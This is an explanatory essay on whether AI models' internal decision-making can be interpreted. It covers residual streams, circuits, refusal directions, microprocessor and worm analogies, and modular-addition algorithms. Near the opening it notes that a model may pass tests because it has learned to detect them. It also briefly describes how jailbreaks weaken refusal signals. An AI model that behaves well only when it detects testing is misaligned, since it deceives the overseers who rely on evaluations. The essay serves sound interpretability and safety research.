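# Can the internal decision-making of AI models be interpreted?

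## What can be observed inside a model, and what it means to interpret a decision

A large language model is a neural network, a very long arithmetic formula that takes in text and computes a probability for each word that might come next. Its developers write the training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the predictions improve, but they do not write the rules that the finished network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out those rules by explaining a model's behaviour through its internal components and how they interact. Much of this work is motivated by safety, because tests of a model's answers cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) add in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a model can behave well in a test because it has learned to detect tests.

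Researchers in this field have an unusual advantage in that they can inspect and change every number inside the system they study. Whether that makes a model's decisions interpretable depends on what the numbers are and what "interpret" means.

### From text to the next word

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A table learned in training converts each token into a list of numbers. That list is the starting value of the token's residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens the stream to an information highway from input to output.

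Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of the same kind. Each layer has an attention part and a part made of neurons.

Attention moves information between tokens. In the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". The model makes this prediction at the final "to", where the residual stream holds no information about Mary until attention brings that information over. An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head scores the tokens so far against the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens to the current token's stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied this kind of sentence in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads.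 They found three heads near the end of the network that put on average 59% of their attention on the correct name and copy it towards the output.

Neurons work on each token's list separately. Suppose the residual stream for one token is only three numbers long: 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. A neuron has a weight for each of them, say 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0. Weights are numbers that stay the same after training, whatever the input. The neuron multiplies and adds:

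(2.0 × 0.5) + (−1.0 × 1.0) + (0.5 × 2.0) = 1.0

The neuron then adds another fixed number, the bias, which is −0.4 here, to get 0.6. A simple function changes any negative total to zero and leaves positive totals unchanged, so the neuron's activation on this token is 0.6. The neuron multiplies 0.6 by its output weights, say 1, 0 and −2, and adds the results to the stream, which becomes 2.6, −1.0 and −0.7.

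That is the whole of what one neuron does. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives a full layer in one line, leaving out some rescaling:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + f_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is a token's residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ is what the attention heads add and $f_\ell$ is what the neurons add. Because layers only add to the stream, its final value is the starting list plus every contribution, and a researcher can examine how much each component added. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software that runs the model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

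A "decision" in such a system is therefore a preference among next tokens. For example, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Haiku to begin refusals with "I apologize", so *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses the model's choice of the word "I" as a stand-in for its decision to refuse.

### What someone who holds the weights can do

Anyone with a copy of the weights can record every activation on any input. Running the same input again with the same hardware and settings gives the same numbers. The random draw that picks each token happens after the network's computation, and they can make it repeatable too.

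Researchers can also change a model's activations and observe the effect. Ablation removes a component's contribution. For example, they can set the neuron's 0.6 to zero, run the later layers as usual, and see whether the prediction changes. Zero is a somewhat arbitrary choice, since later layers may rely on a component's usual output. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results, so they instead replaced each activation with its average over a set of reference sentences. They also used patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. They ran the Mary and John sentence, ran a version with three unrelated names, and copied the outputs of individual heads from the second run into the first. If the preference for "Mary" fell sharply, the head had carried information that the prediction depended on.

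Neuroscientists can do little of this. Chris Olah, a founder of the field, contrasts the two disciplines in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). A neuroscientist records from a limited number of cells with a limited number of stimuli, and the recordings are noisy. The animal dies or its neurons change, and no other laboratory can study the same brain. Even a complete map of a brain's connections would not show how strong each one is. In an artificial network, the weights are the connection strengths, and every laboratory can study an identical copy. All this requires access to the weights, and people who use a model through a company's chat service see only text.

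### The argument from full access

It is easy to conclude from this that interpretation must be possible. Olah writes in his essay that "in principle we have everything we need".

1. The weights and the input together determine the probabilities for the next token. Nothing else enters the calculation.
2. Whoever holds the weights can record every number in that calculation, for any input.
3. They can also change any of those numbers, rerun the rest and see what difference the change makes.
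4. So whatever led to the decision lies among numbers that they can see and test.
5. People can work out what those numbers stand for, in terms they can follow. (*This is the step that full access does not supply.*)
6. Therefore people can interpret the model's decisions.

Steps 1 to 4 are sound for any model whose weights are available. Step 5 is a claim about meaning, which recordings alone do not establish. For example, a quite different stream, 0, 2.0 and −0.5, gives the neuron above the same sum of 1.0 and the same activation of 0.6. The activation alone is therefore not enough to determine which stream produced it, let alone what the two streams have in common.

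Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap.

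For this reason many researchers look for meaning in patterns across neurons. A feature is a pattern, often a direction in the space of possible activations, that represents one concept. Barez and colleagues require that the pattern's strength predicts when the concept is present, and that changing it changes the behaviour connected with that concept. A circuit is a set of connected components, such as features, neurons or attention heads, that together carry out an identifiable step of computation. One common way to find features is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features. Bricken and colleagues, who used this method, leave open whether a model is really made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact.

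The meaning must be in the numbers somewhere, since they produce sensible answers, but this shows only that some exact description of the decision exists, and the full list of weights and activations is already one. Step 5 of the argument needs a description that is far shorter and still accurate, in concepts that people have or could learn. Such a description may not always exist. Barez and colleagues cite work suggesting that some of what a model computes has no faithful description in ordinary language. Larger models are also harder to describe. Olah could propose studying every neuron in the early layers of a 2014 image network because there were only about 1,000 of them. Lindsey and colleagues used 30 million features to approximate Claude 3.5 Haiku and still missed part of what it computes.

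### Three things "interpret" can mean

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines understanding a network's decision-making as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, "even on arbitrary inputs", or to achieve other practical goals. These achievements differ greatly in difficulty, so it helps to distinguish between reading a state, explaining the steps and ruling something out, and to try each on the same decision, such as a chat model's refusal to answer "how to kill the lights in my room?"

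Reading a state means saying what an activation represents. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) recorded the residual stream of three open chat models at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens that the chat format adds after it. At each position, they separately averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it answered. They then compared these averages with the activations for harmless requests that the model refused. At the end of the request, these activations mostly lay near the harmless average, but at the end of the markers they lay near the refused average. In the lights case, then, the network probably represented the request as harmless and refused it anyway.

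An intervention supports treating these as two separate states. The researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. The right answer was "No". Pushing the activations in the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests moved the answer towards "Yes". Pushing them in the refusal direction tended to leave it at "No", which fits a signal for declining better than a judgment about harm. Still, the cluster results are averages over many prompts, so they describe the typical mistaken refusal and could be wrong about this one.

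Explaining the steps means following the computation from the request to the refusal. For the lights request, that would mean finding which parts of the model responded to "kill" (if that was the trigger), what they added to the residual stream and how this raised the score of "Sorry". When Zhao and colleagues deleted the marker tokens, refusals of plainly harmful requests fell from 96% to 59% in Llama 3, and from 100% to 85% and 98% to 81% in the other two models. Much of the refusal is therefore computed after the request has ended, but this result doesn't identify the trigger. The wording of a refusal is little help either, since Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at refusals by more than one route. A direct question about making a bomb activates features for harmful requests. A question about which sport an unknown "Michael Batkin" plays leads to an apology through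 features for being unable to answer. These features are active by default, and a familiar name would have suppressed them.

An auditor may want to rule out a behaviour, for example by establishing that no wording will get the model to help with a dangerous request. Even a correct and complete account of the lights case would not settle that, because another prompt may take a different path through the model. Zhao and colleagues found that certain jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training, weaken the refusal signal but leave the representation of harm largely in place. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing may not be the only place where refusal is represented. They also say that showing a capability is absent requires looking inside the model, since behavioural tests can confirm only that a capability is present.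 To show absence, an explanation has to account for everything relevant in the network, including parts that did nothing on the prompts tested.

### Faithfulness and completeness

An explanation can be clear and plausible but wrong, so an interpretation has to pass some test other than whether it makes sense to a reader. An interpretation is faithful if it matches what the model computes, which researchers can check with interventions. It is complete if it leaves out nothing that could change the conclusion drawn from it. Wang and colleagues defined numerical measures of faithfulness and completeness for the task with Mary and John.

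"Interpretability in the Wild" studies how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right name is Mary. It measures the model's preference by subtracting the wrong name's score from the right name's. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The paper proposes a circuit of 26 attention heads and tests it by replacing every head outside it with that head's average activation. The average difference was then within 0.46 of the whole model's. The circuit alone therefore kept 87% of the preference, which makes it a fairly faithful account by this measure.

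Completeness is harder. If a model has two identical circuits running in parallel, and either is enough to produce the answer, an explanation that describes only one reproduces the behaviour perfectly but misses half the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found something similar. When they ablated all three heads that copy the name, the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads copied it instead. These backup heads do not normally move the name to the output, so an analysis of the intact model would have missed them.

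Their completeness test therefore removes the same group of heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still agree, whichever group is removed. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible groups, too many to try, so the researchers tested a sample. The gap between the circuit and the model was small for random groups and for groups of heads with the same function. A search for the groups with the largest gaps found some of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's whole preference for the right name.

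The two tests gave different results for a smaller circuit that left out the backup heads. Its gap on the faithfulness test was only 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but random sampling was enough to show that it was incomplete. Checking only whether each circuit reproduced the behaviour would therefore have favoured the smaller one, even though it was the worse explanation.

An incomplete account of a circuit can still be useful for predicting errors. The circuit relies on detecting which name occurs twice, so Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating both names in a sentence would lead the model to choose the wrong one. GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time on these sentences, against 0.7% normally. A control sentence of the same length that repeated only the wrong name caused no such increase. They concede that people could have found these sentences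 without knowing the circuit. Predicting that the model will fail on a certain kind of sentence also requires a correct account of only one mechanism. A guarantee that it will never fail requires a correct account of the others too, so the gap of 3.09 matters for that purpose.

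## A microprocessor and a worm: systems mapped in full and still poorly understood

Two systems outside AI provide a test of the argument that full access makes a model's decisions interpretable. One is an old computer chip that a team has reconstructed down to the last transistor, and the other is a small worm whose neural wiring diagram biologists published in 1986. The chip is the better test because engineers already know how it works and can check any conclusion drawn from the data.

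### Three video games on a simulated chip

The MOS 6502 was the processor of the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari games console. A team called Visual6502 dissolved the chip's casing with acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, which are electrical switches. The team's simulator reproduces the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, accurately enough to run the original games.

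In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated the simulated chip as an animal with three behaviours: starting up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They could record everything without noise and alter any part of the chip. They applied the methods that neuroscientists commonly use on brains.

One such method is to damage a part and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor in turn to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. For 1,565 transistors the damage made no difference. For 1,560 it stopped all three games, for 200 it stopped two, and for 186 it stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) It would be wrong to call one of those 186 a "Donkey Kong transistor", as a neuroscientist who saw the same result in a brain might, because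 each transistor helps to carry out some simple operation, such as adding two bits, that any program can use. A transistor may seem specific to Donkey Kong only because that game needs the operation before its first picture and the other two don't. Jonas and Kording doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

Neuroscientists also describe a cell by its tuning curve, which plots the cell's activity against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel the console had just displayed. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five shown in the paper is directly involved in setting it. Jonas and Kording suspect the relationship reflects different stages of the game.

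Correlations were no more helpful. Among 64 transistors, most pairs were only weakly correlated, but predictions that assumed independence were badly wrong about how often many of them switched on together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in real neurons and often expect it to reveal how the cells interact, but the chip produces it with one type of switch and very simple interactions. Average activity across regions of the chip also showed rhythms resembling brain waves, which were by-products of the computation.

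A statistical test called Granger causality did somewhat better. It infers that one region influences another if the first region's past activity improves predictions of the second's. It correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which holds results of arithmetic. In the game Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

Finally, Jonas and Kording applied dimensionality reduction to all 3,510 transistors at once, looking for a few patterns over time that could be mixed in different proportions to approximate each transistor's activity. They chose six patterns because six gave the most interpretable results, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. One pattern followed the clock, the regular pulse that keeps the chip's steps in time, and another followed the clock's opposite phase. A third tracked whether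 the chip was reading from memory or writing to it. These matches are correct, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information. The patterns would also have been much harder to interpret without the list of known signals.

The experiment covered only the games starting up, with nobody playing, and Jonas and Kording say that removing transistors would have taught them more if they had also controlled exactly which instructions the chip was running. They argue that neuroscientists would fail to understand the chip "given the approaches they are currently taking", not that nobody could work out a chip from such data.

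### The units that engineers use

Engineers do understand the 6502, and Jonas and Kording use that understanding as the standard that the other methods fail to meet. In the engineers' account, the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. An instruction might tell it to add the contents of two registers. The part that adds is made of one-bit adders, each made of a few logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors.

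A one-bit adder given 1 and 1 outputs 0 and carries 1. Eight of them in a chain can add any two eight-bit numbers. "It adds" is therefore a correct description for all 65,536 pairs of inputs, whichever game is running, while a transistor-level account would need to list which transistors are on for each pair. The argument from full access depends on short, accurate descriptions like "it adds", and none of the analyses of the chip produced this one. Jonas and Kording remark that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip had them.

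In a neural network, the neuron is the counterpart of the transistor. Neurons are easy to record and remove because of how the software works, but that is not evidence that they are good units of explanation. Features and circuits are attempts at better units, and the microprocessor results suggest how to judge them. A strong response to a concept is not enough, since the five transistors responded strongly to brightness. It is also not enough that removing a unit affects one behaviour. Removing any one of the 186 transistors did cause the game to fail, but this did not show what the transistor was for. A good unit's outputs should follow from its inputs by a rule that also works on behaviours researchers did not use to find it.

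Researchers who study language models can at least create the controlled conditions that Jonas and Kording lacked. Wang and colleagues isolated one small computation by comparing sentences that differed only in their names. The harder problem is that a trained network may lack the tidy modules that designers built into the 6502. The Stanford article *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether a hierarchy of modules can summarise one at all. The same uncertainty applies to a trained network, since training rewards good predictions whether or not the network's parts are easy to describe.

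### A worm with 302 neurons

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and many scientists hailed the 1986 map of their connections as a blueprint for the flow of signals between them. That map was incomplete, with a major gap among the neurons of the ventral cord, according to *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*. Such a map, called a connectome, shows which neurons are connected and the number of contact points, or synapses, in each connection. It does not show how strong a connection is, and often does not show whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

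Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured the signals themselves in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active. In each of 113 worms, they stimulated one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and watched the others. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all pairs in the head. Of these, 1,310 (6%) showed a response reliable enough to pass a strict statistical test.

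The researchers then simulated the same experiment from the wiring. They took the strength of each connection from the connectome, estimated its sign from gene expression and made common assumptions about how the neurons behave. The simulation got some things right, in that pairs with a large predicted response tended to have a larger measured one. Overall the fit was poor. The usual score compares the measured responses $y$ with the predictions $\hat{y}$ and the average response $\bar{y}$:

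$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y-\hat{y})^2}{\sum (y-\bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect prediction scores 1, and guessing the average for every pair scores 0. The simulation scored below 0. Fitting the strengths and signs of the connections to the measurements, without adding new connections, improved the score but left it low.

The wiring predicts the worm's signals poorly partly because its neurons also release chemicals that drift to cells they have no connection with. The neuron RID, for example, strongly affected three types of neuron that the wiring predicted would not respond. In mutant worms that cannot release these chemicals normally, the responses shrank or disappeared. Even in the mutants, though, the wiring predicted the signals poorly.

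*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a 2024 preprint from the same laboratory, gives a more favourable picture of the connectome. Its model allows connections only where the worm has synapses and learns their strengths from the recordings. For worms it had not seen, the model's predictions matched the responses to stimulation 92% as well as repeated measurements matched each other. Models with scrambled wiring did much worse, and extra connections did not help. So the wiring matters, once researchers have recordings from which to learn the strengths. The 92% is relative to noisy measurements, however. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter, in *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery* (2025), that variation between animals could hide some of the signalling that happens outside synapses.

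Predicting neurons' responses does not settle which groups of neurons work together. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, sorted the same 188 head neurons twice, into 20 groups by wiring and six by measured signals. On a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, the two groupings scored 0.105. The clear exception was the pharynx, the feeding organ, whose neurons have only two connections to the rest of the network. Some mismatch is natural, because the measured signals include indirect routes. Still, grouping neurons by clusters in the wiring would mostly give different units from grouping them by how they affect each other.

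Research with a narrower aim has made more progress. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) models about 15 neurons that control movement and receive input from more than 100 others, with parameters fitted to whole-brain recordings. The model reproduces the worm's seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing.

### What the fruit fly's wiring predicted

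The fruit fly's brain has more than 125,000 neurons, and a complete map of them appeared in 2024. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a crude simulation built from that map. Every simulated neuron had identical properties (Mineault, 2026, *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*). The strength of each connection was its number of synapses multiplied by one brain-wide constant, which the researchers set by trial and error. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the model correctly predicted which neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to start feeding. Experiments that silenced or activated neurons in living flies supported its predictions, according to the review *Connectomes* (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026).

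The fly result looks better than the worm's, but finding the neurons on the route from sugar to feeding is an easier test than predicting the size of the response in every pair of neurons. Mineault adds that wiring drives much of what a fly does and varies little from fly to fly.

A second model from 2024 needed tuning as well as the wiring map. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, fixed the connections to match the map, then tuned the properties of neurons and synapses until the network performed a visual task. The tuned network predicted which neurons respond to motion, including some that nobody had identified as motion-sensitive. Kyllmann and Keesey take the need for tuning as clear evidence that wiring constrains what a circuit does without determining it.

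Better units also helped researchers work out what some of the fly's neurons do. Biologists knew of two subtypes of a visual neuron called Dm3, whose branches seemed to scatter at random across the visual system. Sorting the cells by their connections revealed a third subtype and showed that the branches of each subtype line up along one axis of the eye's hexagonal grid. In *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, Seung (2024) used the three subtypes to predict that these cells help to detect shapes by responding to the orientation of edges. Recordings from living flies later confirmed this. More recent models have also made previously untested predictions. Kyllmann and Keesey describe one that identified a neuron called DNb08 as a trigger for rhythmic leg movements, and flies moved their legs rhythmically when experimenters activated it.

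Realistic behaviour is much weaker evidence than a confirmed prediction about a particular neuron. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a simulation based on the worm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, though worms have no legs and the researchers called the model "biologically meaningless".

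### What carries over to AI models

Much of the difficulty in understanding the worm comes from its biology. Its responses varied from trial to trial and from animal to animal, sometimes in sign, and its connectome leaves out much that affects them. A researcher who has a model's weights faces neither problem, and a transformer has no equivalent of the chemical signals that travel outside the worm's wiring. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) lists further gaps in the worm data, including electrical junctions that maps often capture incompletely and voltage measurements that cover only small areas at a time.

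Interventions on the worm are also slow, with a 40-minute session allowing about 80 stimulations, one every 30 seconds. The preparation changes the animal as well. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second, compared with 0.15 for normal worms, so their signals may also differ. Recording a language model's activations does not disturb it, and each new run takes only computing time.

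Even when interventions are easy to run, researchers must still choose which ones to make. Jonas and Kording altered transistors one at a time, but the chip's 3,510 transistors form about 6.2 million pairs, and a part that seems useless may matter only when another part fails, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. A frontier model has far more parts than the chip, so researchers need some idea of what its units are before they can decide what to test.

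The problem with the digital sphinx also arises in AI research. Researchers often train a second network on a model's activations, for example to detect whether the model represents some concept. If the second network is powerful enough, it may work out the answer itself, so its success is weak evidence of what the model was doing.

For these reasons the chip is the closer comparison. Jonas and Kording had the complete, noise-free data that worm biologists lack, and the standard methods still produced misleading results. They recommend testing any method first on a system that people already understand. Nobody has an engineer's diagram of a large language model, so a wrong but plausible account of how one works could go undetected for a long time.

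## A small network whose algorithm was fully worked out

The 6502's designers could explain how it worked, but researchers have to recover a trained network's algorithm from its weights. In the best-known success, described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For example, 60 + 70 is 130, so the right answer is 17. Explanations of this network are easy to check because there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions and anyone can work out the answers.

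The network has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons. It reads the two numbers and an equals sign, then scores each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on 30% of the questions, going through them 40,000 times. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the other 70%. After about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorised answers could not have produced this jump, so the network must have learned a general method.

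### Addition on a circle

The method resembles adding hours on a clock, but with 113 marks on the dial, spaced 360/113 (about 3.19) degrees apart. Each number corresponds to an angle, and adding two numbers means adding their angles. A total of 360 degrees or more wraps round the dial, which is the same as taking the remainder after dividing by 113.

The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, the horizontal and vertical positions of a point on the circle. If $w$ is the angle of one step, the network calculates 60 + 70 as follows.

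1. The network looks up both numbers in the table that converts tokens to lists of numbers. For 60, at 191.2 degrees, the cosine is −0.98 and the sine is −0.19. For 70, at 223.0 degrees, they are −0.73 and −0.68. The network does not need to know any trigonometry for this, since the table only has to hold 113 values for each wave.

2. The attention heads and neurons combine the two points using standard identities:

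$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here the cosine is 0.72 − 0.13 = 0.59 and the sine is 0.14 + 0.67 = 0.81. These are the coordinates of 54.2 degrees, the angle for 17.

3. The output weights compare this point with the point for every possible answer $c$:

$$\text{score}(c) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

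The score is highest when $c$ is the right remainder, because the angle left over is then zero and its cosine is 1. So 17 scores 1, while its neighbours 16 and 18 score 0.9985. This gap of about 0.0015 hardly favours the right answer once the network converts scores into probabilities. The network would have to multiply all the scores by about 650 to make 17 even 2.7 times as probable as 18, and training penalises the large weights this would need.

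The network solves the problem by using several dials at once. On a dial with frequency 14, each step is 14 times as large, so the numbers go round the circle 14 times. The closest rivals to 17 on this dial are 9 and 25, which score 0.998. But they score −0.990 on a dial with frequency 35, so adding the two scores rules them out. The numbers 1 and 33 score high on both dials but negative on a dial with frequency 52. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the best rival about 2.6.

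### The evidence for the algorithm

A neat explanation based on circles could be as misleading as the "Donkey Kong transistors", so the interventions are an important test of it. Nanda and colleagues measured their effect with the loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the right answer. Guessing evenly among 113 answers gives a loss of 4.7, while the intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

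The researchers first broke the network's scores down into waves, which is possible for any table of numbers. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the 40 components that belong to the key frequencies, out of 12,769, lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest seem to be mostly noise.

They also tested individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a short formula using the sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for over 85% of the variation in the neuron's activation. Replacing the activations of all 433 with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Finally, they took the neurons' combined output and removed the ten directions that carry the sine and cosine of the five sums. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than guessing.

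These tests are much stronger than removing transistors one at a time. They include both removing the parts covered by the explanation and keeping only those parts, and they cover all possible inputs. Four more networks that started from different random weights learned the same method, each with a different set of three or four frequencies. The explanation is still an approximation. It leaves 79 neurons without a good formula, and the five waves account for 95% of the variation in the output scores.

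Knowing the algorithm also helped explain the sudden jump in accuracy. The researchers measured how well the network would have done at different points in training with only the key frequencies. From about pass 1,400 to pass 9,400, the network still failed on unseen questions, but the circular method was already forming. The jump came later, when the penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers that had been masking the method. A developer who watched only test scores would have missed the change until it was nearly complete. However, the researchers had to know the final algorithm before they could look for its early signs, and they could not predict when the jump would happen.

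Working out the algorithm took far longer than training the network. Neel Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that he needed "a week and a half of staring at the weights" to find it, then another week or two to refine it. He also said that a researcher at DeepMind had found the same algorithm independently, so the result did not depend on one person's guess.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks to add two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 59. Some had ordinary attention and seemed to use the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which the researchers named the Clock. In others, the researchers fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally. These networks also reached perfect accuracy, but apparently by a different method, which the researchers named the Pizza.

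The Pizza algorithm averages the two points instead of adding their angles, so the result lies inside the circle. On an ordinary 12-hour clock, 1 and 3 average to a point in the direction of 2. So do 12 and 4, though their point is nearer the centre. Every pair that adds up to 4 lands somewhere on the same line through the centre, so the line reveals the sum. The weakness is that opposite numbers cancel out. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, both land exactly at the centre even though their sums differ. The score therefore depends on how far apart the two inputs are:

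$$\text{score}(c) = |\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor, which the Clock lacks, let the researchers tell the two algorithms apart. When they reduced a fixed-attention network to one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer only 33% of the time, and three together 91%, so this network also relies on combining several frequencies to correct the errors each makes alone. As the researchers gradually increased the strength of attention, the trained networks switched abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Many others learned neither algorithm. By the researchers' strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers they trained to full accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all, and they left the rest for later study.

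If networks that learn the same arithmetic task from the same data end up with different algorithms, researchers can learn little about one network from an explanation of another.

Later work suggests the difference was much smaller than it seemed. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' networks, one of each kind. They grouped the neurons by frequency and examined each group's inputs together. In both networks these inputs formed the flat disc expected from the Pizza, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation. Neurons in the supposed Clock network also responded most strongly when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a sign of the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but "does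 not occur naturally in practice".

If they are right, much of the original account survives, including the circles, the handful of frequencies and the final cosine. But in the middle step, the neurons would receive a plain sum of waves rather than a finished angle. The main ablations acted on the neurons' outputs and on the final scores, so they are good evidence about what the neurons output but much weaker evidence about how the neurons compute it.

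McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, describe the networks more generally, using the Chinese Remainder Theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each fact alone leaves several candidates, but only 10 satisfies both. Similarly, each frequency in the network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, as frequency 14 did with 17, 9 and 25, and only the right answer is in every set. The match with the theorem is approximate, because the modulus, 113, is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. They found this pattern in networks with and without attention, from one to four layers deep, and showed that the number of frequencies grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

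Whether these networks share one explanation therefore depends partly on the level of detail, since they may all use waves to narrow down candidates but differ in how particular weights do it. Some details remain unknown even for these networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) notes that Zhong and colleagues had confirmed one step of the Pizza algorithm only by listing the neurons' outputs for every input, without explaining how the neurons produced them. McCracken and colleagues could not say how many neurons each frequency needs, or why some networks learn a few frequencies and others learn all of them.

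### Many explanations that pass the same tests

A more basic problem is that several explanations of one fixed network may all pass the tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) chose networks small enough to check every possible explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computed XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler operations in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers wanted to know which method the network used, and where in the network.

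They first found 85 circuits that give the right answers with the rest of the network removed. They then labelled each neuron in a circuit with a logical operation that matched its activations, and found an average of 536 different labellings per circuit. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each would fit. They tested each placement by changing a value in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether both gave the same output. The two algorithms passed perfectly in a total of 159 placements. Altogether the network had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

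When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations the circuit-first method found rose from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Language models seem to allow more than one explanation too, since *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that different methods of circuit analysis can produce different circuits for the same behaviour.

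Méloux and colleagues offer several replies to their own result, one of which is that an explanation does not have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that start from different quantities and predict the same motions. This reply works when the goal is prediction. It is less reassuring to an auditor who wants to know whether a model refused a request because the request was harmful or because it contained a certain word, since those explanations would require different repairs.

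Another reply is to make the tests stricter, for example by requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving a part out. Preferring the smallest circuit was not enough to single out one explanation in their experiments. They accept that tiny networks may be unrepresentative, but they think that anyone who believes the problem disappears at scale should have to show it.

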